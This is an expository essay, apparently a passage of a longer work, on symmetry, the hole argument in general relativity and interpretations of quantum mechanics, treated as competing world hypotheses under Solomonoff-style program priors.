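In letters published in 1717, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked Samuel Clarke, who was defending Isaac Newton's physics, what would change if everything in the world switched east and west. Newton held that space is a set of places that exist whether or not anything occupies them, so Clarke had to accept that every body would be somewhere else. Leibniz thought that nothing would change, because all the distances between bodies would be the same. Philosophers now call Newton's side substantivalism and the other side relationalism, which holds that only material things and the relations among them exist.

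Two simpler changes raise the same question. A shift moves all matter by the same distance throughout history, say a metre to the left. A boost gives all matter the same extra velocity. If x(t) is a particle's position at time t, the two together turn it into

x(t) + a + vt

with the same a and v for every particle. Subtracting one particle's position from another's cancels the added terms, so distances don't change. Accelerations don't change either, because a constant velocity adds nothing to them. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation involve only masses, distances and accelerations, so if a history obeys them, the shifted or boosted history does too.

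| Quantity | After a shift | After a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and relative velocities | Same | Same |
| Acceleration | Same | Same |
| Absolute velocity | Same | Different |
| Absolute position | Different | Different |

### From symmetry to unreality

A symmetry of a theory is, roughly, a transformation that turns any history the laws allow into another that they allow. (A symmetry of a single structure, by contrast, leaves that structure unchanged.) A quantity is variant if some symmetry of the theory changes it, and invariant otherwise. Many physicists and philosophers infer that variant quantities aren't real. Dasgupta (2015), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, sets out the inference in steps, which for absolute velocity are as follows:

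1. Suppose that Newton's laws are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. Absolute velocity varies under a symmetry of those laws, the boost.
3. So nobody can detect absolute velocity.
4. Other things being equal, we should not believe in structure that nobody can detect.
5. So we should conclude that absolute velocity is not real.

The third step needs an argument. A smooth train ride shows only that ordinary events don't reveal uniform motion, and a more sensitive instrument might. Suppose someone builds a device that displays "at rest" when given a body at rest. Now consider a world exactly like this one, but boosted north at 5 miles per hour. Since a boost is a symmetry, that world obeys the same laws. The body is moving there, but all relative positions are the same, including those of the lit dots on the screen, so the device still displays "at rest". Its reading therefore doesn't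 depend on whether the body is moving. The same reasoning applies to any other device.

In the fourth step, "detect" is meant broadly. Nobody can see an electron, but it counts as detectable because it can move a dial. The qualification "other things being equal" lets Dasgupta hold that Newton was right to believe in absolute velocity, even though Newton knew that his laws made it undetectable. Newton also knew that water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides, which shows that rotation has real effects. He had good reason to think that relationalism, the only alternative he knew of, could not account for this. Today there is a better alternative, Galilean spacetime, which specifies which paths through spacetime are straight but doesn't include places that persist over time. Bodies in it have accelerations but no absolute velocities.

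Dasgupta rejects a more common version of the inference, in which variant quantities are unreal because they are redundant. Absolute velocity is redundant because we can state Newton's laws without it and change its value without violating them. But it isn't obvious that everything real has to make a difference to the laws. If we could see absolute velocity, we would believe in it however redundant it was, so the inference has to rely on undetectability.

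### Which symmetries count

The rough definition of a symmetry is too broad. Ismael and van Fraassen point out in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure* that it allows any rearrangement of the physically possible worlds, including one that exchanges a world of two particles for a world of three. If all such symmetries connected descriptions of the same world, only one world would be physically possible. Ismael and van Fraassen therefore count a symmetry as a sign of superfluous structure only if it also preserves everything we can perceive, such as colours and textures, in every physically possible world.

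Two worlds shouldn't be merged into one hypothesis just because they look alike. A Newtonian world that contains only an empty rotating bucket looks the same as one that contains only an empty bucket at rest. Ismael and van Fraassen would still distinguish them, because the rotation would show if there were water in the bucket. A prior that merged all worlds that look alike would therefore lose a distinction that the laws rely on.

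Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, object that the test should concern what we can measure, not what we can perceive. Otherwise it might merge worlds that our instruments can tell apart. Dasgupta requires symmetries to preserve appearances by definition, because he doubts that any purely mathematical definition could guarantee it. Read and Møller-Nielsen object that we then have to know which worlds are observationally alike before we can identify the symmetries, and once we know that, we can use Occam's razor to remove the duplicates without them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use symmetries to find duplicate world hypotheses. We can check a formal symmetry against the laws alone, but we need a bridge rule to check whether worlds are observationally alike.

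Wallace (2019) argues in *Observability, redundancy and modality for dynamical symmetry transformations* that whether a variant quantity is unobservable or unreal depends on how the symmetry extends to other systems, especially measuring devices. In the classic example of Galileo's ship, no experiment inside a closed cabin reveals whether the ship is at anchor or sailing smoothly. But a boost of the ship alone is a real change, which people on shore can see. *Empirical consequences of symmetries* (2011) states the general point that a transformation can be a symmetry of part of the world without being a symmetry of the whole. A boost is undetectable to everyone only if it applies to everything, including the shore.

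In Newtonian physics, the symmetries of isolated parts are also symmetries of the whole universe. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) gives an example from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, where this fails. An isolated black hole has approximately the symmetries of a spacetime that is flat far away, but a universe whose space closes on itself doesn't have those symmetries. So we can't always infer the symmetries of a world from experiments on its parts.

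Even the undetectability of absolute velocity is still disputed. *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe* (2026) argues that Wallace's proof relies on an unjustified stipulation that a symmetry never changes a device's readout. Dasgupta's device argument makes a similar assumption when it treats worlds with the same relative positions as looking the same. This assumption is plausible for brains made of particles, but it concerns observers, not mechanics. In a world hypothesis, it means the bridge rule must not refer to absolute velocity. Under a bridge rule that makes someone see red whenever their brain moves faster than 5 miles per hour through absolute space, absolute velocity would be observable, although Newton's laws would still have the same symmetries.

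### Reinterpreting a theory or rewriting it

In *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, Møller-Nielsen (2016) distinguishes two views about when we can treat boosted worlds as the same world. On the interpretational view, we can do so even while keeping Newton's absolute space in the mathematics. On the motivational view, which he defends, the symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a clear account of what that one world is like. Until we find one, we have to treat the boosted versions as different worlds that nobody can tell apart.

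Shifts and boosts then need different treatment. A shifted history is isomorphic to the original, because pairing each place with the place a metre to its left preserves all the structure. We can count the two as the same possibility by saying that places have no identity apart from their relations to each other. No such pairing exists for a boost. For example, a lone particle at rest occupies one persisting place forever, whereas a moving particle passes from place to place. To count boosted histories as the same possibility, we have to replace the mathematics, perhaps with Galilean spacetime.

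Newton's theory has a further symmetry that accelerates all matter together and adjusts the gravitational field to compensate. A particle at rest with no force on it can therefore be experimentally indistinguishable from one accelerating in a gravitational field. Another reformulation, geometrised Newtonian gravity, is needed to remove the theory's distinction between them.

A defender of the interpretational view can object that Møller-Nielsen must believe in undetectable facts until someone finds the right reformulation. He accepts this, but replies that Newton's theory at least explains why they are undetectable, while the interpretational view has no comparable explanation of acceleration. In Newton's theory, acceleration is the rate at which absolute velocity changes, so someone who keeps the theory but denies absolute velocity has to say what acceleration is. This reply is convincing,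 and it matters for a prior because a test for isomorphism will find shifted duplicates but not boosted ones.

### The hole argument, step by step

General relativity has a much larger group of symmetries. It describes a world made up of a manifold, a metric and matter. The manifold is a set of points, each a possible location of an event, with enough structure to distinguish smooth curves from jagged ones. The metric fixes the lengths and durations along those curves. A diffeomorphism is a one-to-one map of the manifold onto itself that is smooth in both directions. If we use such a map to move the metric and matter to new points, the result satisfies Einstein's equations whenever the original did. This property is called general covariance.

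A simplified example uses a line of points in time labelled by numbers. At first the numbers are seconds, and a lamp flashes at point 5. The "hole" is the stretch between points 4 and 6. A smooth map leaves everything outside the hole in place, but moves what was at point 4.8 to point 5 and what was at point 5 to point 5.3.

| | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Where the lamp flashes | Point 5 | Point 5.3 |
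| Time from point 4 to the flash | 1 second | 1 second |
| Time from the flash to point 6 | 1 second | 1 second |
| Time from point 4 to point 5 | 1 second | 0.8 seconds |

Durations move along with the flash, so every clock gives the same readings before and after the move. Only the first and last rows differ, and in both a point inside the hole is identified by its number, which no clock can detect.

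The argument itself, following Pooley (2020), in *The Hole Argument*, runs like this:

1. Take a spacetime that satisfies Einstein's equations, and choose a moment in it and a region that lies entirely later. The region is the hole.
2. Choose a diffeomorphism that leaves every point outside the hole where it is but moves some points inside.
3. Use it to move the metric and the matter. By general covariance, the result is another solution.
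4. The two solutions agree about every point up to the chosen moment, but disagree about some later ones. For example, a galaxy passes through a certain point in one and misses it in the other.
5. If points are real things, the two solutions represent different futures, and the laws allow both.
6. So the laws and the entire past don't determine the future.

The hole can be as small as we like, so even complete information about the rest of spacetime wouldn't determine what happens inside it. Unless a step in the argument is wrong, we therefore have to give up either determinism or the view that the points are real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument* (1999), the same dilemma arises for special relativity and some versions of Newtonian physics, if we write them so that the fields can move around the manifold in this way.

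### From Einstein to Earman and Norton

Einstein devised the argument late in 1913. While looking for a theory of gravity, he had failed to find generally covariant equations that agreed with Newton's theory for weak gravity, and had published a compromise that was not generally covariant. He imagined a hole, a region without matter, and asked whether the matter and the metric outside it would determine the metric inside. He found that no generally covariant theory could guarantee this, and concluded that all such theories violated what he called the Law of Causality. The mathematician David Hilbert also accepted the argument for a time.

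In November 1915 Einstein published generally covariant equations after all. He explained why in 1916, arguing that the physical content of a theory consists entirely of coincidences, such as the meeting of two particles. A diffeomorphism moves both particles' paths together, so the particles still meet, and on this view the original and transformed solutions represent the same world.

Historians regarded the hole argument as a simple mistake until John Stachel showed in 1980 that it was not trivial. In 1987 the philosophers John Earman and John Norton used it to argue against substantivalism. Their "acid test" for a substantivalist was Leibniz's question of whether moving everything three feet east would make a different world, and they treated a diffeomorphism as the modern equivalent of that move. They accepted that determinism might be false, but thought it should fail only "for a reason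 of physics", not because of a belief about points that makes no difference to any observation.

### Giving up the points, or determinism

Earman and Norton preferred to reject substantivalism and accept Leibniz equivalence, the principle that two distributions of fields represent the same physical situation if a diffeomorphism turns one into the other. All the ways of filling the hole then represent one situation. But someone who denies that the points are real has to explain what the manifold represents. One option is that fields are extended objects in their own right and the manifold represents only how their parts connect and overlap. Another is to find mathematics without points. Earman tried this with "Leibniz algebras", but distinct algebras can also represent the same situation, so the problem seems to return. Gordon Belot has argued against applying Leibniz equivalence everywhere,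 because in some parts of general relativity, transformations that preserve the metric may relate physically different situations.

A substantivalist can also accept the indeterminism and argue that it is harmless, because physics only has to determine the pattern of events. The two futures share that pattern and differ only in which spacetime points have which roles in it. This difference is purely haecceitistic, like a swap of two individuals that changes nothing else.

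But a theory can determine the pattern and still seem indeterministic. Pooley describes a law for a world with one A particle midway between two B particles. At a fixed time, the A particle must move towards one of the B particles, but the law doesn't specify which. Every allowed future has the same pattern, so the law counts as deterministic if only patterns matter. This is a problem for anyone who defines determinism by patterns, because the law still seems to leave something open. It is less clear that the hole argument leaves anything open in the same sense, since someone watching the A particle would be waiting to see which way it goes, and an observer in the hole would have no similar outcome to wait for.

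### Metric essentialism and sophisticated substantivalism

Tim Maudlin keeps both the points and determinism by claiming that each point has its metric properties essentially. If the curvature of spacetime at a point has a certain value, nothing with a different curvature could be that point. If we take one solution to represent a possible world, the other assigns the same points properties they couldn't have, so it doesn't represent a possible world.

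Maudlin agrees with Leibniz's opponents that moving all the matter would make a different world. He says the proper equivalent in general relativity is to move the matter and leave the metric where it is. The result usually violates Einstein's equations, so it doesn't threaten determinism.

We want to say that the curvature here would have been greater if there had been a star nearby, but on this view that is impossible, because the curvature is essential to this point. Maudlin answers that such claims are about a different spacetime whose points correspond to ours. This makes the essential properties look like a device for avoiding the hole argument, since the theory itself seems to allow the metric to have been different.

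Many philosophers now prefer sophisticated substantivalism, which holds that spacetime points exist but that there are no facts about which point is which beyond their places in the whole pattern. On this view, there is only one way to fill the hole, because the two solutions have the same pattern. Dasgupta has objected that nobody has fully explained how points can be real if there are no further facts about which of them has which properties. Møller-Nielsen, who holds a version of sophisticated substantivalism, compares points to the nodes of a network. The comparison makes the view easier to picture but doesn't fully answer Dasgupta, since we normally think of a network as connecting nodes that already exist.

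### Whether the mathematics poses the problem

James Weatherall thinks that the argument rests on a misuse of mathematics. In a paper he first circulated in 2014 and published in 2018, Weatherall (2014), in *Regarding the "Hole Argument"*, compares it to a puzzle about whole numbers. Add 1 to every whole number and define a new kind of addition to match:

n ⊕ m = n + m − 1

Now 1 behaves as 0 used to, since 1 ⊕ 5 = 5. The old and new systems contain the same numbers, and they are isomorphic under the map that takes n to n + 1, which takes the old zero to the new zero. They differ about which number is the zero only if we compare them using the map that takes each number to itself, which is not an isomorphism.

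Weatherall finds the same switch in the hole argument. The two spacetimes are equivalent under the diffeomorphism, which matches each point with one that has the same properties. They differ at a point only if we match each point with itself, and under that map they aren't equivalent. In the lamp example, the diffeomorphism matches point 5 with point 5.3, where the lamp flashes in both cases. Weatherall concludes that we can accept general relativity without facing the dilemma.

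Bryan Roberts answers in *Disregarding the 'Hole Argument'* (2014) that people are free to choose how mathematics represents the world, and that Weatherall's rule would be "a crippling limitation on mathematical modelling". Pooley and James Read, in *On the Mathematics and Metaphysics of the Hole Argument* (2021), also deny that correct mathematics is enough to block the argument. Pooley's own version of this reply is the most effective. Suppose there are differences in which point is which, but the mathematics can't express them. Then the theory allows either all the possibilities that differ only in this way or none of them, so for anyone who believes in such differences, the theory is still indeterministic.

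In *Mathematical Responses to the Hole Argument* (2021), Bradley and Weatherall treat several mathematical replies, going back to Brent Mundy's in 1992, as a single argument. The disagreement is over whether the hole argument assumes that the same point occurs in both solutions, when the solutions contain no information about which points are the same. Bradley and Weatherall identify this disagreement well, but a substantivalist can still hold that the world contains that information even though the theory doesn't.

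Hans Halvorson and JB Manchak rely instead on a theorem of the physicist Robert Geroch, which implies that a map that preserves the metric and moves nothing outside the hole also moves nothing inside it. They infer that no mathematical fact supports the hole argument. *What Price Fiber Bundle Substantivalism* (2025) replies that the theorem only rules out moving points within the hole while the metric stays as it is, whereas the hole argument moves the metric too. This reply seems right. In the lamp example, the map doesn't preserve the original durations between numbered points, and the argument doesn't require it to.

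*Hyperdeterminism* (2025) considers restricting physics to analytic functions, which are so regular that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. A map that leaves the outside of the hole unchanged then can't change the inside, so the hole argument fails. But the same regularity means that the fields in one small region determine the fields in the whole universe, which is a serious drawback. Shifts are analytic too, so the restriction doesn't remove all the duplicates.

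### One world, many strings

None of these philosophers was writing about priors over programs, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. Moving the origin of the coordinates generally changes the string for a world, as in Hutter's world of tiny balls. If Leibniz equivalence is true, applying any diffeomorphism that a program can compute also generally gives another string for the same world. Causal sets avoid coordinates, but a program that prints one still has to number its elements.

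There are three ways to treat the strings: add up their weights, choose one as the standard, or count them as rivals. To compare these approaches, consider a loop of 1,024 cells coloured in a repeating pattern of black, white, white, white, and a second loop in which one of the black cells is white instead. Starting to print at a different cell gives a new string, unless the pattern looks the same from there, so the regular loop has 4 strings and the flawed loop has 1,024. Suppose the regular pattern takes 100 bits to describe and the flaw takes 20 more, and specifying one of a loop's strings takes another 2 bits for the regular loop and 10 for the flawed one.

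| Treatment | Regular loop | Flawed loop | Odds, regular to flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the program weights of all the strings | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | About a million to 1 |
| Use a standard string that needs no extra bits | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | About a million to 1 |
| Keep one string but include the bits that name it | 2⁻¹⁰² | 2⁻¹³⁰ | About 268 million to 1 |
| Treat all the strings as equally likely rivals | 4 strings | 1,024 strings | 1 to 256 |

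Adding up the weights of a loop's strings gives the same odds as choosing one standard string, because the flawed loop's extra strings exactly offset the extra bits needed to specify each one. Treating the strings as rival hypotheses also gives these odds if each keeps its program weight, since the weights add up when we ask which loop is real. Strings for the same loop then differ only on a question no observation could answer, such as which cell is really the first. Giving every string equal weight would instead make an observer who has seen only the regular pattern expect a flaw somewhere, merely because the flawed loop has more descriptions. Equal weights are also impossible for diffeomorphisms, because infinitely many strings can't all have the same positive probability.

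A standard string is the tidiest option when we can find one. For the flawed loop, we could start printing at the flaw. For the regular loop, we could start at any black cell, because all 256 give the same string, so symmetry causes no trouble. In general relativity, we could likewise use physical landmarks, describing the curvature where two galaxies meet instead of at a numbered point. *The Hole Argument for Reference Frames* (2024) links the hole argument to the difficulty of defining such local observables. A program might have to search an infinite universe for suitable landmarks, and no general method can tell whether two descriptions are of the same world. Putting the observer at the origin would be easier, but the world hypothesis would then contain a "you are here" mark, which belongs in the bridge rule.

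Adding up the strings' weights requires no such search, but the sum hides how the individual weights depend on the choice of coordinates. Describing the lamp's world with the flash at point 5.3 takes extra bits to specify the distorting map, so a program prior favours the version with the flash at point 5. A reasoner who believed in real points and used this prior would be confident about what fills the hole, based only on which coordinates are easiest to write down.

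The same happens with boosts. Zero has a short description, so a program prior over worlds in Newton's absolute space favours a universe whose matter is at rest overall over one that drifts north at 5 miles per hour. Merging isomorphic worlds doesn't change this, because boosted worlds aren't isomorphic in Newton's space. Adding up the weights doesn't remove absolute velocity from the hypotheses either. As with an idle register, the prior penalises absolute space only for the few bits that introduce it. Dasgupta's fourth step is much stricter: we shouldn't believe in undetectable structure at all when an equally good theory does without it. A reasoner who follows this rule has to choose hypotheses in which absolute velocity can't be expressed, such as worlds set in Galilean spacetime.

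## Quantum interpretations as competing world hypotheses

Physicists stopped believing in absolute velocity once they had a theory that didn't need it. They still disagree about what kind of world quantum mechanics describes, and the very different worlds they have proposed would look the same, or almost the same, to the people living in them.

A wave function gives a complex number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of a system, and Schrödinger's wave equation determines how these numbers change. Suppose a measurement has two possible outcomes, v and w. Just before it, the wave function has the form

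Ψ = αv + βw

The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, gives the two outcomes probabilities of |α|² and |β|². For example, amplitudes of √0.9 and √0.1 give probabilities of 90% and 10%. Experiments have confirmed the rule's predictions to as many as 13 decimal places, according to *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026).

The wave equation never chooses between v and w. If it also applies to the measuring device and the person reading it, the wave function ends up containing one person who saw v and another who saw w. There are three main responses:

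- In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, both people exist. Information about the result spreads into the surroundings, a process called decoherence, and the two parts of the wave function practically stop interfering with each other. Physicists call such parts branches.
- In collapse theories, the wave function jumps to one of the two parts, with the Born rule's probabilities. The Copenhagen interpretation applies this jump whenever someone makes a measurement, often just as a rule for calculating. Other theories treat it as a physical process.
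- In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions, and the wave function guides them. Nothing collapses, but people see only where the particles are.

Theories in which the wave function physically collapses can be tested. In the theory that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle's wave function shrinks to a small region at random, about once in 300 million years. A visible object has so many particles that one of them collapses almost at once, which makes the rest collapse too. Keeping a large enough object in a superposition for long enough would refute the theory. The collapses should also heat matter slightly, and experiments have already ruled out some versions of the theory. Bohm's theory would make different predictions from standard quantum mechanics only if the particles' positions somewhere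 didn't follow the Born rule.

### Three programs and Yudkowsky's argument

Hutter uses two programs to describe a universe. The first prints the universe, and the second finds an observer's data in it. The first program would need the following under each of the three views.

| View | Contents of the program | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | Initial wave function and wave equation | Every branch |
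| Collapse | The same, plus a collapse rule and a list of random outcomes | One outcome of each measurement |
| Bohm | The same as many worlds, plus a guiding law and the particles' initial positions | Every branch of the wave, and one path for each particle |

The many-worlds program is the shortest, although its output is enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, based a well-known defence of many worlds on its shortness in *Decoherence is Simple* (2008). He was answering critics who thought Occam's razor counts against a theory with so many worlds.

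Yudkowsky replies that Solomonoff induction counts the bits in a program, not the memory it uses when it runs. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, but chemistry doesn't need a separate law for each one. The wave equation likewise generates all the branches, so a program doesn't need to list them. Critics used the version of Occam's razor that counts objects against the suggestion that nebulae were distant galaxies, because it added so many stars.

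He also imagines a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe stops it from ever affecting us again. The theory that the ship vanishes at that point needs an extra law, so Occam's razor would favour it only if we counted objects instead of laws. A collapse rule looks like the same kind of extra law, since it deletes branches that have practically stopped affecting ours.

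This convincingly answers the complaint about numbers, but Yudkowsky adds that anything a theory must mention explicitly counts against it. If you explain a billiards shot by ten particular collisions between ten particular balls, all of them count against your explanation.

### Printing one observer's data

A Solomonoff hypothesis has to print the observations of one reasoner. A program that prints the whole wave function prints every result of every measurement, so someone still has to find the part that matches the reasoner's record. A commenter on Soares's post *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* raised this objection. If we find that part by hand, the program's length leaves out the information needed to locate it, which is also why Champernowne's number seemed to be an excellent theory of everything.

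Soares agrees that a wave function and the Born rule don't yet amount to a hypothesis. A program can easily produce one observation by using the Born rule to choose an arrangement of all the particles, then printing what an eye at a certain place would see. Producing a second observation is harder. If the program makes a fresh choice, the observer jumps to an unrelated branch. If it evolves only the exact arrangement it chose, the particles' momenta become random, because a particle with an exact position has a completely uncertain momentum.

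One reader suggested that the program choose only the state of the eye and discard every part of the wave function inconsistent with it. This would also determine the state of the rest of the world, because the rest of the world is entangled with the eye. The method works if the discarded branches never interfere with the remaining one. It requires a definition of an eye, but another reader pointed out that a bridge rule for a classical world does too.

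Physicists using the Copenhagen interpretation also make predictions by discarding the other results and rescaling what is left. A many-worlds program that follows one observer therefore has to do much of what a collapse rule does, although it does so in Hutter's second program instead of the first.

### A hundred even-odds outcomes

Suppose an observer has measured 100 quantum systems, each with two equally likely outcomes. The record is 100 bits with no pattern, and every hypothesis must include a source for those bits.

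| View | Extra rule | What determines the record | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | How to find and weight branches | The address of one branch among 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |
| Collapse | When and how the wave function jumps | The random outcomes | 100 |
| Bohm | How the wave guides particles | The initial positions | 100 |

In Bohm's theory, the first outcome depends on which half of the possible starting arrangements, weighted by the Born rule, the particles were in. The second depends on which half of that half they were in, and so on. After 100 outcomes, the observer has narrowed the starting arrangement down to one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities.

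A reasoner doesn't need to know the address in advance. Soares notes that Solomonoff induction can spread its weight over many programs, each with the same physics and a different list of outcomes. Each measurement then eliminates half of each view's remaining weight, so the relative odds of the three views stay the same. The outcomes could be described in fewer bits only if they had a hidden pattern, as they would if 't Hooft's automaton produced them from a short rule and a simple starting grid.

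*Demystifying Born's rule* argues that Bohm's theory compares well on the length of its extra rules. A many-worlds program has to select an arrangement of particles for the observer, so it ends up about as complicated as Bohm's, which already contains one. Readers replied that the known versions of Bohm's theory need a preferred way of dividing spacetime into moments, even though no experiment could reveal it. They also said that no version yet covers everything in modern field theory, such as the creation of pairs of particles. We can't fairly compare the length of an incomplete law with that of a complete one. Nobody has written the routine that finds an observer in a wave function either, so we don't know which of the three programs is shortest.

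### Unequal odds and the Born rule

Now suppose that each outcome has odds of 0.9 to 0.1. An efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on an outcome of probability p, which is about 0.15 bits for the common outcome and 3.32 for the rare one. (Codes achieve fractions of a bit by describing many outcomes together.) The average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

If we ignore the amplitudes and weight the two branches equally, each outcome takes 1 bit to record. A typical record of 100 outcomes takes about 47 bits with Born weights and 100 with equal weights, so the likelihood ratio is about 2⁵³ to 1 in favour of Born weights. If it took 50 bits to state the Born rule, using it would save that many bits after about 94 measurements.

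A program without the Born rule could learn the frequencies from experience. By Hutter's estimate that n observations justify ½ log₂ n bits of a constant, this would take a little over 3 bits for 100 measurements of one kind. But the program would have to start again for each new kind of experiment, whereas the Born rule gives the frequencies for all of them.

The Born rule therefore justifies the complexity it adds, but the amount it adds differs among the three views. In a collapse theory, the rule is part of the law. In Bohm's theory, it may add almost no complexity. *Demystifying Born's rule* compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, because slightly uncertain starting positions soon spread out into the distribution that the Born rule gives. This works only for suitable wave functions and for starting positions that are not specially arranged. Many worlds has to derive the rule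 from the wave equation or add it as a further assumption. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) calls the interpretation's dynamics simple, but lists probability among its notable difficulties.

### Counting branches

The simplest derivation would give each of J branches a probability of 1/J. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) points out that this generally disagrees with the Born rule. The number of branches also isn't well defined, because decoherence is gradual and there is no exact moment when one branch becomes two.

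Saunders has revived branch counting with a more careful rule, under which branches with equal amplitudes have equal probabilities. We can then divide the branch with weight 0.9 into nine parts of weight 0.1 each, for instance by attaching a device with nine possible readings. With the other branch, that makes ten equal parts, nine of which contain the common outcome. The rule is an assumption, though, and *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that it doesn't follow from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

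David Deutsch and David Wallace try to derive the Born rule from decision theory, by proving that anyone with sensible preferences about bets on quantum outcomes must weight the outcomes by that rule. Saunders argues in *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) that no single-world theory has linked chance to rational choice so well. But the axioms about sensible preferences aren't part of the wave equation. A Solomonoff program contains no preferences, so its code would have to include the weights before it could use them to forecast anything.

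Other proposals change the physical law so that counting worlds or branches gives the Born rule, but this makes the law longer. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations* replaces branches with many Bohm-like worlds that never split or meet, and the fraction of worlds entering each branch then agrees with the Born rule. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) derives the rule from the number of future branches, on the grounds that a branch with a larger amplitude produces more of them. The ordinary wave equation has no such effect, because multiplying a branch by a constant doesn't change how it evolves.

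### Whether many worlds can have probabilities at all

Adlam and Barandes argue that no repair can succeed. They say that a theory can obtain the Born rule in only three ways, and that many worlds blocks each of them:

1. It could adopt the rule as an axiom. But branches aren't among the basic ingredients of the theory, since they emerge through decoherence. Adlam and Barandes compare this to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then decreeing that they must be yellow.
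2. It could deduce the rule. But a conclusion about probability needs a premise about probability. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction of red marbles is 43%, but nothing has a probability of 43% until someone draws a marble. Many worlds has no such draw, because every branch occurs.
3. It could infer the rule from past results. But every pattern of results occurs in some branch, and Adlam and Barandes say that only very rare branches show the Born frequencies.

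The third argument depends on how we count records. If each of 100 measurements has two possible outcomes, with Born weights of 0.9 and 0.1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. Fewer than one in a billion of them contain the more probable outcome at least 80 times, but those records have more than 99.9% of the total Born weight. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) replies that calling these records rare means giving every record the same weight, which is already a choice of probability measure. It adds that collapse doesn't explain the Born rule either, because saying that the wave function jumps to an outcome with its Born probability only states the rule.

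This reply succeeds against the third argument and shows that collapse has no explanatory advantage. But it relies on adding the Born rule as a postulate, which the first argument was meant to forbid. That prohibition matters little for a prior over programs, because a program can compute the branches and then apply a weighting rule to them, just as it could print a table and then colour it yellow. The extra instruction makes the program longer, so the only question is whether what it adds justifies the added length.

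Leaving out the weights would also make many worlds too easy to confirm, because almost any observation occurs in some branch. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) warns that the mere existence of a low-weight branch shouldn't count as strong support. The branch's address prevents this in the accounting above, since a record with a Born probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ needs an address of about 500 bits.

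### Two algorithmic approaches

Solomonoff's theory already assigns probabilities, so it might also yield the Born rule. *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability* (Randall, 2014) relies on a theorem that Andrew Gleason proved in 1957. Gleason showed that, except in the smallest systems, the Born rule is the only rule that meets two conditions: the probability of an outcome doesn't depend on which other outcomes the measurement could have had, and the probabilities add up to 1 for every possible measurement. Randall argues that the first condition is harmless if probabilities come from programs, but offers no new proof.

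A shorter version appears in Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*. He imagines a machine that makes three copies of you. Two of them open a box and see a live cat, in rooms that are identical in every detail, and the third sees a dead one. You should expect a live cat with a probability of 2/3, even if the two identical copies count as a single observer. Randall concludes that we shouldn't count distinct observers, and he counts programs instead. The chance of a next experience is then proportional to

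2^(−ΔH)

where ΔH is the number of extra bits needed to describe that experience, given a description of the present one. This weight depends only on the branch in question, so Randall applies Gleason's theorem and gets the Born rule.

Randall's argument has a gap where it uses Gleason's theorem, which requires probabilities that add up to 1 for every measurement. He gets them by dividing the weights by their total, but that total could differ between measurements, and then the probability of an outcome would depend on the alternatives. He also gives only a rough reason why a branch with a large amplitude should take few extra bits. To match odds of 0.9 to 0.1, the two values of ΔH would have to differ by log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, and the argument doesn't yield that number. The lengths of shortest programs are whole numbers, so on their own they can't give a ratio of 9 to 1.

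Lloyd and Dreyer (2013), in *The universal path integral*, change the program prior itself. In quantum theory, a path integral adds up an amplitude for every possible history of a system. Lloyd and Dreyer extend the sum to all programs that halt:

the sum of 2^(−length of p) × e^(2πi U(p)) over all programs p

U(p) is the program's output, read as a binary fraction. It acts as an angle, so the contributions of different programs can cancel. Suppose two 10-bit programs describe the same event. If one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1/2, their contributions are 2⁻¹⁰ and −2⁻¹⁰, and the event gets no weight from them. If both output 0, their contributions add up to 2⁻⁹, which is squared to give a weight of 2⁻¹⁸. One program alone would give 2⁻²⁰, so the second program quadruples the event's weight, whereas in Solomonoff's mixture it would double it.

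The sum contains every computable quantum theory. But it doesn't explain the Born rule, because Lloyd and Dreyer take the squaring of amplitudes from ordinary quantum mechanics. They apply it only to sets of histories that don't interfere, because when two histories interfere, the probability of one or the other doesn't equal their two probabilities added together.

### Which computations a quantum state runs

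Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers another way to pose the question. Instead of asking which branch is real, one can ask which computations a quantum state runs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from 2024, answers this for a simplified agent with a memory tape and a policy, which specifies what it does after each series of observations. The construction has four steps:

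1. The agent, its tape and its surroundings all follow the wave equation, with no collapse.
2. The agent has no opinion at all about which policy it will follow.
3. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities for every quantity that anyone could measure on the whole system. The physical state consists of the values of all these quantities. Quantum mechanics doesn't give joint probabilities for quantities that can't be measured together, so the belief is a set containing every joint distribution that fits the separate ones.
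4. The bridge transform works out which of the policy's outputs the physical state depends on, and so which observations some copy of the agent has made.

Suppose an event has a Born probability of p, and let u be the greatest probability that no copy of the agent sees it. On the Copenhagen view, the event goes unseen with a probability of exactly 1 − p. In this theory,

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ u ≤ 1 − p

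The upper limit comes from considering only what is written on the tape. The lower limit comes from comparing two policies that differ only in what the agent does after seeing the event. The smaller p is, the more alike the resulting wave functions are, and the square root is the most that any measurement could distinguish them by. This square root corresponds to the distance between the lamp's two distributions in the simpler example of the bridge transform.

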